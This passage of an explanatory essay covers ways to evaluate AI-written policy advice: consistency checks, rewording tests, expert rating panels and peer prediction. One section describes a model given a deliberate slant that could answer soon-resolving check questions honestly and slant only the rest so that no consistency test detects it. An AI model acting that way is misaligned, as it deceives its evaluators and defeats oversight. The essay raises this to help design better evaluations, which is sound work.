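FutureSearch thinks these problems matter more than logical errors, which it says frontier agents rarely make. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) likewise found that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. These assessments may overstate how consistent models are. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about events and their opposites in separate sessions, and the sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by about 22 points (root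 mean square). The simple checks are still worth running, but they can't catch the problem in the Austrian example.

### Counting the points a repair has to move

FutureSearch, a company that builds and tests forecasting agents, has a model review an agent's forecasts by theme and revise the ones that don't fit the rest. In the Austrian example, a sensible revision would raise the 8% a little and cut the 7% a lot. If the new figures were 9% and 1%, the forecasts would have changed by seven percentage points in total, or an average of 3.5 per question. FutureSearch uses this average as its measure of inconsistency, so lower is better.

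The company tried the method on nine agents and 1,430 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes it already knew. The agents did their research in a frozen copy of the web so they couldn't look up the answers. The reviewing model worked through the forecasts in date order and could draw only on questions the agent might already have seen.

Agents that needed less repair also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed 0.96 points of repair per question and had the best Brier score, while the least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 and had the worst. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine agents, 26 differed significantly in consistency and 22 in Brier score.

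The extra pairs are hard to interpret. When Brier scores can't separate two agents, we don't know which is the better forecaster, so we can't tell whether the consistency measure ranked them correctly.

FutureSearch also scored the repaired forecasts. All nine agents' scores improved, but only four of the gains were clearly more than noise, and those four ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0031 on the Brier scale. These gains are small, though 0.003 is roughly the gap between second and fourth place on the company's leaderboard. The agents whose forecasts needed the most repair tended to improve the most.

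### How much of this is consistency?

The evaluation includes only nine agents, and they aren't independent because several run the same model with different settings or software. Even with nine independent agents, an observed correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true one between about 0.4 and 0.97. FutureSearch wrote the evaluation, and it also invented the method and uses it in its own forecasting. It does disclose awkward details, including eight revisions in which the reviewer reached one number in its reasoning but recorded another.

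The questions resolved within weeks or months, so the link with accuracy over ten years is as uncertain as it is for the simpler checks. FutureSearch still calls consistency the best signal available when developers can't wait for outcomes, although it wouldn't trust any single number over a decade. Percentage points also suit the ministry badly, because a fall in risk from 2% to 1% counts the same as one from 50% to 49%, even though the first halves the risk.

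A bigger problem is that the reviewer is also a model, and its score depends on its own background knowledge. Recognizing that Austria is an unlikely target, for example, requires some knowledge of Europe. The score therefore partly measures how far an agent's forecasts are from those the reviewer would make. If the reviewer is well informed, that distance will predict accuracy whether or not consistency matters. Researchers could test this by showing the reviewer each forecast alone, letting it revise the number, and checking whether the size of its revisions predicts accuracy as well as the consistency score does. If so, the score is effectively a second opinion, which is useful only until the agents are better informed than the reviewer.

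A reviewer's common sense can catch some ignorant forecasters whom simpler probability checks let through. FutureSearch concedes that an agent answering 50% to every question would be perfectly consistent and useless, but that agent would fail a check based on FutureSearch's own example. It would give a 50% chance that Russia invades at least one other European country and a 50% chance that Russia invades Austria. Together, those forecasts imply that any invasion would include Austria, which a reviewer would recognize as implausible.

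Yuan and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater's AI lab and at MIT, give more reason to doubt that consistency itself improves forecasts. They took forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions, generated logically related questions for each, and compared ways of revising the forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method of revision | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that exclusive, exhaustive outcomes add up to 100% |
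|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 gets the related forecasts and must make them consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| A formula moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 reads the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and answers again | −5.8% | −18% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| A smaller model, trained for accuracy and consistency, reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
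| The same, without the training for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| The same as the fifth row, but without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

Telling GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts made them perfectly consistent but less accurate. The trained model did much better. It kept all of its accuracy gain when the researchers removed the reward for consistency, but lost most of it when they hid the reasoning. Re-examining the evidence behind several forecasts, with training on real outcomes, seems to help. This doesn't contradict FutureSearch, whose reviewer also reasons about each revision. But it suggests that an official who finds two conflicting figures in the memo should go back to the evidence for both rather than just ask the model to make them agree.

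### Beliefs and preferences with no outcome

Nothing will ever settle the memo's central claim, that a health service should own the machines holding its records. A bet on it would never pay out, so the argument from guaranteed profits doesn't literally apply. But logic still limits which probabilities fit together. Whatever one thinks about privacy, the claim that the ministry must own the machines and hold the encryption keys can't be more probable than the claim that it must own the machines.

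*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) describes ACCoRD, a benchmark of consistency checks that makes up a fifth of the index. Separate instances of a model give probabilities or preference orderings on conceptual questions, and the benchmark tests whether their answers fit together. For instance, a model asked to compare two considerations at a time might rank privacy above cost, cost above speed, and speed above privacy. No set of priorities could justify all three rankings, and they could be used to justify a memo that puts any of the three first.

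Models generated nearly 14,000 of these constraints, covering 18 types, and an automated pipeline filtered them. The researchers checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. This manual check seems especially important because apparent contradictions on conceptual questions often disappear on a second reading. For example, the claims that owning the machines is better for privacy and that renting them is better can both be true if the first is about the threat from a foreign company and the second is about the threat from a careless hospital employee.

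As of August 2026, even the best models were well short of full consistency. Cooper and colleagues consider inconsistency on a set of questions a good sign that people shouldn't trust the model's reasoning on those questions by default. But consistency isn't enough to justify trust, since a model that ranked options only by cost, giving no weight to privacy, could rank all of them without contradicting itself.

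### Changing the question to test the advice

A one-word recommendation such as "build" cannot be internally inconsistent, but an evaluator can change the question and see whether the answer changes. Good advice changes when relevant facts change, but not when irrelevant ones do.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out the general form of a consistency test. The evaluator picks inputs that are related in a way that people can verify and that implies how the correct answers must be related, even if nobody knows those answers. If the model's answers aren't related in that way, at least one of them must be wrong.

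"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests this approach on chess, where engines play better than any human judge. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the value of a position that has no pawns or castling rights. The engine Leela Chess Zero scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 such positions, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, the engine estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, then lowered its estimate to 0% after Black played it. Even a beginner can see that these two estimates are inconsistent.

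Giving the engine eight times as much search cut the number of failures only three- to sevenfold. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. Passing a handful of tests is therefore very weak evidence that a strong model is consistent.

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 real suspects, then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but not on a worse one. They also tested a smaller model trained to detect human rights violations. Rewording a random fact of a case rarely changed its finding, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation. Both models are now very old, but the method applies directly to policy advice, because an official who can't say what the right decision is often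 knows how a new fact should affect it.

Wording still affects the advice that newer models give. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models the same probabilities framed as gains or as losses, and the category of recommendation changed in 32.4% of the groups of questions, although direct switches between yes and no were rare. Greater capability alone may not fix this. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that neither larger models nor more reasoning consistently reduced the influence of context on choices, and that written reasoning increased it in two of the Qwen models.

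*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) combines several tests into a certificate for a model's choice between two options. The researchers repeat the question ten times, then reword it and swap the order of the options. They then make the situation narrower (HR managers instead of managers), and then broader or just related (all employees). Advice gets the lowest grade if it fails the repetition or the rewording, and the highest if it passes every test. GPT-5.6 Sol got the lowest grade on 25 of 100 everyday and professional questions, and the small Llama 3.1 8B got it on 81.

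The models' stated confidence did not reliably show whether they would give the same advice again. When asked whether a musician should sell out a 100-seat venue or sell 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one, two models reported 100% confidence in their advice but reversed it when asked again.

Vardi and Sedoc treat some reversals as useful information rather than faults. A model may waver because the options are nearly equal, and if its advice changes when the question becomes narrower, the reader has found a condition the advice depends on. To validate the grades, Vardi and Sedoc compared them with how much people agreed on the same questions, and found correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the seven models. This gives the grades some support, but people can agree on a bad idea. On 40 further questions, where experts had specified the right grade in advance, the certificate matched it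 between 30% and 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Advice that never changes

A model that always recommended the fashionable option would get the highest grade on this certificate. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina reported something close to this in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026, and called it "trendslop". According to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, the researchers made seven leading models choose between two strategies on each of seven familiar tensions in management, such as whether to automate work or augment workers, and whether to compete on price or on a distinctive product. They varied the wording of the prompt and the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates. In *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, Rogelberg (2026) puts the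 total at 15,000 simulations.

On most of the tensions, nearly all the models kept choosing the same side. They favoured distinctive products over low prices, augmentation over automation, and the long term over the short term. They differed noticeably only on whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths. Describing the company in detail reduced the bias only modestly. When the researchers didn't force a choice, the models often recommended doing both, which strategy scholars consider risky.

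Giving the same advice in different contexts is a fault only if the right advice differs between them. Knowing that a company is a conglomerate doesn't settle whether it should compete on price, so some of this stability could be reasonable. The stronger evidence of a fault is that the models preferred long-term strategies even where short-term measures might decide whether the company survived. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small replication with 240 runs on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that both models were much more sensitive to context. Specific details about the organisation made GPT-4o reverse its advice completely. The two results are compatible if models respond to decisive facts and give fashionable advice when the facts are vague, but 240 runs on two older models can't establish that.

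It is also possible for advice to change too much. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) works out how far financial advice should move when a client reports a different tolerance for risk. People answer such questions inconsistently, and stable facts about them already predict part of the answer. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's answers on different occasions, and R² the share of the variation in answers that the stable facts predict. The best estimate of the client's real attitude then moves by a fraction λ of any change in the stated answer:

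λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

Based on these figures, which come from a panel survey of household finances, an adviser should treat a one-step change in the answer as a change of about a third of a step in the attitude. Nobody has measured how consistently ministers answer questions about privacy, but an adviser who reverses a recommendation because the minister sounded more worried one day is probably overreacting.

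### Three tests for the ministry's memo

Officials can run tests of both kinds by giving the model the same papers in new sessions, with one thing changed.

| What officials change | What the advice should do |
|---|---|
| The wording: a 40% chance of going over budget instead of a 60% chance of staying within it, with renting listed before building | Stay the same |
| A decisive fact: the wait for a grid connection grows from four years to six, eight and twelve | Become less favourable to building at each step, and switch to renting by twelve years, because the centre would open after the ten-year programme had ended |
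| The value of control: the ministry says it would pay 10 million for control over its records, then 20 million, and so on up to 50 million | Switch from renting to building at about 28 million |

Suppose a model writes a memo on whether a ministry should build or rent a system for its records. In the memo, building costs 140 million if the project stays within budget and 190 million if it doesn't. With a 60% chance of staying within budget, the expected cost is 160 million. Renting for ten years costs 160 million at today's prices, or 120 million if prices halve midway. With a 70% chance that prices halve, the expected cost is 132 million. Building therefore makes sense only if control over the records is worth at least 28 million to the ministry, or somewhat more if the ministry is especially averse to overruns. If the model recommends building even when control is worth 10 million, its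 advice doesn't follow from its forecasts and may instead come from having learned that owning one's data sounds responsible.

Officials need enough sessions to tell a real effect from chance. Suppose the model recommends building in nine of ten sessions with the original wording and in five of ten with the new wording. A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in seven even if the wording made no difference. Thirty sessions with each wording would be much more informative and would cost little compared with a computing centre.

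### Is a coherent but false worldview hard to produce?

A memo could pass all of these tests and still be wrong. FutureSearch argues that this is unlikely for a capable agent, because each forecast would have to be defensible by itself and all of them would have to be wrong in the same direction, which "takes effort". This argument would be convincing if the errors were independent. If a memo contained twenty forecasts, each equally likely to err in favour of building or against it, the chance of all twenty erring the same way would then be about 1 in 500,000.

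But errors can be consistent without coordination if they have a common cause. If a model overestimates how well public building projects usually go, its forecasts about permits, costs and opening dates will all be too optimistic, and they will still fit together. Models from different developers can share such biases, since they learn from much of the same text. The seven models in the trendslop study mostly leaned the same way. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose between pieces of advice that reflected the values of different regions, and every model picked the Nordic option most often, on average about twice as often as chance would predict. A preference for Nordic values isn't a factual error, but it shows that a second model may share the first one's bias and so fail to detect it.

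A reviewer with the same slant could make things worse. If nine forecasts in the memo rest on the overly optimistic view of building projects, and the tenth is more pessimistic because the model found a recent audit, the reviewer would change the tenth to match the others. FutureSearch's results count against this worry for short-range questions, since the repairs made none of the nine agents less accurate. Recent news probably keeps such forecasts close to the facts. Forecasts about 2036 can't draw on news from that year, so they depend more on general beliefs, and a shared mistake would do the most damage to them.

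A deliberate slant takes even less effort. A company that sells data centres could instruct its model to assume that construction goes smoothly, and a capable model would apply the assumption throughout. The range of defensible forecasts over ten years is wide. The model could raise the chance of staying within budget from 60% to 75% and lower the chance that rental prices halve from 70% to 50%, and a reasonable expert might hold both new figures. Together, these changes cut the estimated extra cost of building from 28 million to 12.5 million, and no consistency check would detect the slant.

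The most promising defence is to ask the same model questions that will resolve soon and that the suspected slant would also affect, such as whether other public building projects will report overruns this year. If the model is too optimistic about construction, its errors should mostly be optimistic too. This works well against an unintended slant, but a deliberate one is harder to catch because a model that can tell which questions will resolve soon could answer those honestly and slant only the rest.

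## Having experts rate the analysis

A consistent memo can still rest on an overly optimistic view of how public building projects turn out. Someone who has managed a few of them might notice this quickly, so the ministry could ask a panel of experts to read and score the memo. How useful the scores are to the minister will depend on how the ministry sets up the panel, starting with whom it invites.

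### Who counts as an expert

People can show expertise on questions that resolve by being right more often than others. Nobody has such a record on whether health services should own computing centres, so organisers usually choose experts by their credentials. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) used CV screening and interviews to choose 47 people who had worked in European business, in areas such as finance, marketing and product development. These experts wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers, such as whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy, and graded the answers of six leading AI models.

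A CV doesn't show whether someone is good at judging advice about a job they have done. Many EuroExec questions concern decisions for boards and chief executives, but the graders' stipend was based on early-career salaries, so some graders may never have made such a decision.

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a test of expertise that needs no correct answers, in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003). An expert should give different scores to things that differ, and the same score to the same thing on different days. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index combines the two:

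index = variance of a rater's scores across different items ÷ variance of the rater's scores for the same item

A rater who gives every memo 7 out of 10 gets no credit for consistency, because the top of the fraction, the variation between memos, is zero. If a rater scores at random, their scores vary about as much between two readings of the same memo as between different memos, so the index is close to 1. To use the index, the ministry would have to give its raters several memos and have them score some of those again weeks later, after they had forgotten their first scores.

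A low index is a good reason to drop a rater, but a high one is only weak evidence that the rater judges well, since an official who graded memos by page count would also have an extremely high index. The ministry could learn more by giving candidates the original plans of thirty old computing projects and asking which ones went over budget. The answers are known, and spotting bad plans is at least part of the panel's job.

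### What the experts score

American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem after their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes proved badly wrong. Their reports often concern questions that take years to settle, if ever. Later reforms included ICD 203, a directive setting standards for analytic "tradecraft". Among other things, a report should describe how reliable its sources are, explain its uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. A reader can check all of these without knowing how events turn out.

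The EuroExec graders used a rubric to score each answer from 1 to 5 on domain knowledge, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication and actionability. They also marked it against a checklist of five to ten points written by the question's author, and ranked all six answers by preference. Arnal and colleagues counted a question as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 on the rubric and met at least 60% of the checklist.

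The graders agreed much more on the checklist than on the rubric. For one answer to the grocery question, the first grader's rubric scores averaged 4.2 and the second's averaged 1.8, but their checklist scores were close, at 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. Across the study, the correlation between two graders of the same answer was 0.29 on the rubric and 0.52 on the checklist.

Agreement between graders doesn't make the checklist a better measure of quality. The grocery question called for a one-page memo recommending one of three options, but the checklist also required capital spending for each of five years and a comparison of labour costs with and without the Italian expansion. Two graders can easily agree that a memo lacks the labour-cost comparison, but this doesn't show that a one-page memo needs one.

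Adding more qualities to the rubric may not add much information either. In EuroExec, each of the five scores correlated with the average of the other four at between 0.63 and 0.82. Good answers may be good in most respects, but a grader who likes an answer may also mark it up on everything, which would make the five scores closer to a single score repeated. Communication and reasoning were the most independent of the five, so they are probably the most worth scoring separately.

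### Hiding who wrote it

Arnal and colleagues removed the models' names and shuffled the answers. This stops a grader from favouring a famous company by name, but the grader may still recognise a model's style. Cooper and colleagues also hid where each text in their dataset of rated arguments came from, but they acknowledge that it is often obvious when a language model wrote one.

The ministry could have someone rewrite the AI's memo in the ministry's usual format and mix it with memos by its own staff. Afterwards, it could ask the raters to guess which memo came from the AI. If most guess correctly, their scores may partly reflect what they think of AI. Raters shouldn't know which option the minister prefers, and they shouldn't see one another's scores until they have written down their own.

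### Scores or rankings

Some graders are stricter than others, which affects their scores but not their rankings. A grader who takes a point off every answer still puts the answers in the same order.

To compare rankings, Arnal and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Two graders' preference rankings had a tau of 0.34. If there are no ties, this means they agreed on which of two answers was better about 67% of the time ((1 + 0.34) / 2 = 0.67), compared with 50% if they had guessed.

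Rankings calculated from the rubric scores agreed about equally well, with a tau of 0.35. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a Pearson correlation of roughly 0.52, well above the 0.29 for the scores themselves. Differences in graders' strictness therefore probably explain a good part of the disagreement on the rubric. Even so, the ten strictest and ten most lenient graders ranked the models in nearly the same order.

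Rankings are less useful to a ministry with only one memo. It could commission two more, perhaps one from its own analysts and one from another model, and ask the panel to rank all three. But the best of three memos may still be bad, so the ministry would need some absolute scores too. These are easier to interpret if the instructions define each score. Cooper and colleagues, for example, tell raters that a critique of an argument deserves 0.5 if it poses a significant problem and has no extremely obvious reply.

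### How many raters

The average of several ratings is more reliable than one rating, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose each expert's score is the sum of a part that all the experts share, with variance S, and an independent personal error, with variance E. The correlation between two experts is then r = S / (S + E). Averaging k experts leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the error by k, so the reliability of the average is

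S / (S + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910. Applied to the two EuroExec correlations, it gives the following.

| Number of raters | Reliability of the average rubric score (r = 0.29) | Reliability of the average checklist score (r = 0.52) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

A common target for reliability is 0.8, which takes ten raters with the rubric and four with the checklist. EuroExec had two raters for each answer. That was enough to compare the models because much of the error averages out over 413 questions, and Arnal and colleagues calculate that 150 would have been enough. A ministry with a single memo can average only over raters, so it needs more of them.

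Tradecraft ratings show the same pattern. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had fifteen people use a rubric based on ICD 203 to rate 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual ratings had poor reliability even after training and calibration, but the reliability of group averages was good to excellent. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per report. That may be too few for an important decision, because if one rater's reliability were 0.4, the average of three would reach only 0.67. The study also measured only agreement between raters, so it can't show that the reports they rated highly were more likely to be right.

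Each grader took about five hours to grade the six answers to one EuroExec question, so having two graders for each of the 413 questions took more than 4,000 hours. At that pace, having ten experts each grade one answer would take a little over eight hours in total. A twelve-page memo might take several times as long, but paying the experts would still cost very little compared with a computing centre.

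### Did the experts beat the models?

The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the EuroExec questions. GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 34.1%, and the other three between 18% and 27%. For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote ideal answers, which two other experts graded without knowing who wrote them. These answers solved 92.4%. Arnal and colleagues conclude that all the models fall far short of the professional standard.

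The 92.4% and 56.9% figures come from different sets of questions. On the same 33 questions, Fable 5 did worse than it did overall, so the gap looks even bigger in a like-for-like comparison.

| On the same 33 questions | Experts' answers | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 92.4% | 39.4% |
| Checklist points met | 94.9% | 54.8% |
| Average rubric score (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 |
| Ranked first | 74% | 9% |

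The experts' lead is very large on the checklist but small on the rubric, where they scored 0.29 points higher than Fable 5, and Fable 5 scored 0.24 points higher than GPT-5.5. Fable 5's average rubric score was also far above the 3 needed to solve a question, so most of its failures must have come from the checklist.

The experts who wrote the answers had also written the checklists, so their answers probably covered most of the points they had listed as essential. The models had no such help, because an automated filter rejected any question whose wording gave the checklist away. The filter is defensible because a good consultant raises important issues without being told to. But each checklist contains what one expert considered important, and another equally good expert might have listed different points.

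The questions were also selected to be hard for models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, tried each question five times. If its answers met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the question's author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both, which typically took about thirty attempts. Any weakness that Haiku shares with bigger models therefore lowers all their scores, but the questions were not screened against human experts in the same way.

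The preference rankings are better evidence that the experts did well. The graders put the expert's answer first in 74% of rankings without knowing its source, although they were also marking the checklists, which may have influenced their preferences. The experts' answers were probably better on these questions, but to find out by how much, Arnal and colleagues would need answers from experts who hadn't written the question or seen its checklist. If those answers met only 60% of the checklist points, most of the gap would disappear.

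### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

If a panel scored conclusions on conceptual questions, the scores would largely reflect how many members already agreed with them. Cooper and colleagues therefore have experts rate individual arguments against a position. Their dataset is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation).

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the idea with utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is whichever produces the most good overall. One objection is that the theory breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. This is a sensible point against someone who ignored the issue, but nearly irrelevant if they explicitly limited the theory to finite cases. People can agree on this whether or not they are utilitarians. Cooper and colleagues also point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same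 arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments.

Someone might object to the memo that holding the encryption keys gives a health service as much control as owning the machines. An expert can judge how much this objection weakens the memo's argument without first deciding whether the ministry should build or rent.

LMCA's raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to the first critique in the table, the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". According to the second, the "ought" comes in with the claim that all her beliefs are true, since this implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought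 to do. Three people rated both critiques.

| Dimension | What it measures | First critique | Second critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 to 0.1 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 to 0.2 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it is arguing | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
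| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 |

The first critique fails because a report of someone's belief is a factual statement, whatever the belief is about. The two critiques look very similar and begin the same way, so a rater who went by style would probably give them similar scores. The raters' near-perfect agreement suggests they were following the logic.

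Strength multiplied by centrality gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If both are 0.5, a reader who found the position convincing should become 25% less confident in it. Raters often can't tell whether a critique is a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product. Raters are also told to give no credit for appeals to authority, so objecting only that most philosophers reject the position gets a strength of 0.

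The September 2025 paper that introduced the dataset describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. Cooper and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the current version has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

### Whether the raters should talk

When LMCA's raters disagree widely about a critique, they discuss it and may revise their ratings, but the dataset keeps the originals. To test the effect of discussion, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate 52 critiques and two more rate some of them. The group then spent seven to eight hours in meetings. Raters were supposed to change a score only because of an argument, not just because others disagreed.

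Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average, using a weighted difference across the rating dimensions, where 0 means no difference. The distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Large disagreements about correctness often came from careless estimates of how much of a critique was true, and these were usually easy to fix. Disagreements about what a text meant were often harder to resolve. The raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on its conclusion, which supports the idea of rating arguments.

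Much of the improvement may not have required a meeting. The distance for Emery Cooper, the main rater, fell from 0.123 to 0.077 after she went back over most of her ratings, before she had seen anyone else's. She could consult AI ratings while doing this, but felt they helped little compared with checking her work. A ministry that can't get ten experts into a room for a day could ask each to reread the memo a week later.

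Discussion also makes agreement harder to interpret. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors, which is no longer true after they have spent a day persuading one another. If one confident member talks the other nine into a mistake, the panel will look almost perfectly reliable. The ministry should therefore calculate reliability from the scores given before the meeting. It can still use the later scores for its decision, since they are probably better informed.

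### One main rater and a ceiling of 85

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the original paper and all but 16 of the current 1,461 arguments. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the arguments have only one. Relying on one careful rater keeps the standard consistent, but it also means the data reflects that person's blind spots.

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, LMCA tests models against these ratings. A model gives each argument an overall rating, and its score is 100 times the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average. The dataset's creators estimate from the agreement between raters that even a perfect judge would score about 85, because the experts' ratings contain errors.

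In the simple model above, a perfect judge's correlation with a set of ratings is the square root of their reliability, so a ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.72. That is far above the 0.29 for one EuroExec grader using the rubric. LMCA's raters had detailed instructions, rated short texts, and knew one another's standards well.

The ceiling applies only if the model is trying to judge arguments correctly. A model that learned to predict Emery Cooper's personal tastes could in principle score above 85 without judging arguments any better. If a model became a better judge than the raters, it would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong, so a score of 85 wouldn't distinguish a model that matched the experts from one that was much better.

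LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026. ACCoRD, the set of consistency checks, makes up 20%. The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a multiple-choice test on decisions that involve copies of oneself or accurate predictions of one's own behaviour. Its 407 scored questions have objectively correct answers, according to Epoch AI. Another 130 questions, which don't count towards the index, cover contested matters such as what to choose in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that divides decision theorists.

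With ceilings of 100 for ACCoRD and DTBench, the ceiling for the whole index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start saturating about a year later. DTBench is already close to its limit, since Fable 5 answers 98% of its questions correctly. The index so far measures how well models judge arguments, not how well they write them. A high score would be a reason to let a model review the ministry's memo, but a weaker reason to trust a memo it had written.

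### When experts agree because they think alike

LMCA's four main raters all work on the same small team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They share interests in decision theory and AI risk, and probably many views about what makes an argument good. Cooper and colleagues found that intuitions about contested conclusions caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation did, but they accept that other raters might have produced a different result.

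The Spearman-Brown formula can't detect a shared bias, because it treats everything the raters' scores have in common as part of what they are trying to measure. Suppose that 30% of the variance in experts' scores comes from the quality of the memo, 30% from the taste of the school they trained in, and 40% from personal error. The ministry could recruit ten experts from one school, or one from each of ten schools with unrelated tastes.

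| Panel | Correlation between two raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation of the average with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experts from one school | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| One expert from each of ten schools | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The panel from one school looks more reliable but is much less accurate. Even a thousand experts from that school would reach a correlation of only 0.71 with true quality. Rewarding these experts for honesty wouldn't help, because they sincerely hold the views that mislead them. An organiser who picks raters because they agree with each other will tend to end up with such a panel.

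Real schools of thought overlap, so the difference will usually be smaller than in this example, but it's still worth measuring. Cooper and colleagues could have philosophers from another tradition rate a hundred of the critiques. If the new raters agreed with the current ones as much as the current ones agree with one another, the worry would mostly go away. The ministry could recruit people who have built public computing centres, people who have moved hospitals to rented computing, and one or two privacy lawyers, then check whether scores differ more between these groups than within them.

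### When disagreement is worth reporting

Arnal and colleagues argue that the diversity of human ratings contains valuable information. Some of it does, but some is error, as when a tired grader misreads a paragraph. Having experts score the same memo twice helps to distinguish real disagreement from error. If the privacy lawyer gives it 9 both times and the finance director gives it 3 both times, they are applying different standards, and recruiting more people like them won't remove the difference. If each person's own scores vary between 3 and 9, the scores are mostly noise and a larger panel will help.

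LMCA's raters still had three large disagreements after long discussions. One was about a critique of the claim that only active interference by others can make people less free, so poverty doesn't. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government removed soon after birth, and challenges the idea that only the second is unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, which more careful reading would not resolve.

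If the ministry's experts split in this way over patient records, an average score of 6 would hide the disagreement, which is what the minister most needs to know about. The finance director and the lawyer may agree on every forecast in the memo and differ only on how much control over the records is worth. In the earlier example, building made sense only if that control was worth at least 28 million. The panel can tell the minister that the advice depends on the value of control, but expertise in computing or law gives its members no special authority to decide what that value is.

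## Scoring judgments against other judgments

If the ministry pays its experts a flat fee, one who studies the memo for two days earns no more than one who skims it. An expert who privately doubts the case for building also loses nothing by praising it to please the minister. Brier scores reward both effort and honesty on questions whose outcome will become known. When there is no outcome to score against, the ministry could score each expert's report against the others' reports.

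Paying people when their judgments agree encourages them to hide unpopular opinions. Suppose each expert privately decides whether the memo's case for building is sound. Those who find it sound expect 80% of the others to agree. Those who find it unsound can see that the memo is persuasive, so they still expect 60% of the others to call it sound. If the ministry pays each expert for matching a randomly chosen colleague, the dissenters can expect to earn more by saying "sound".

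### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a solution called peer prediction. The organiser turns each report into a forecast of what a colleague will report, then scores that forecast. In this example, a report of "sound" becomes an 80% forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will say "sound", and a report of "unsound" becomes a 60% forecast that the colleague will say "sound". If the colleagues are honest, the expected Brier scores are as follows (lower is better).

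| What the expert really thinks | Expected score for reporting "sound" | Expected score for reporting "unsound" |
|---|---|---|
| The case is sound | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| The case is unsound | 0.28 | 0.24 |

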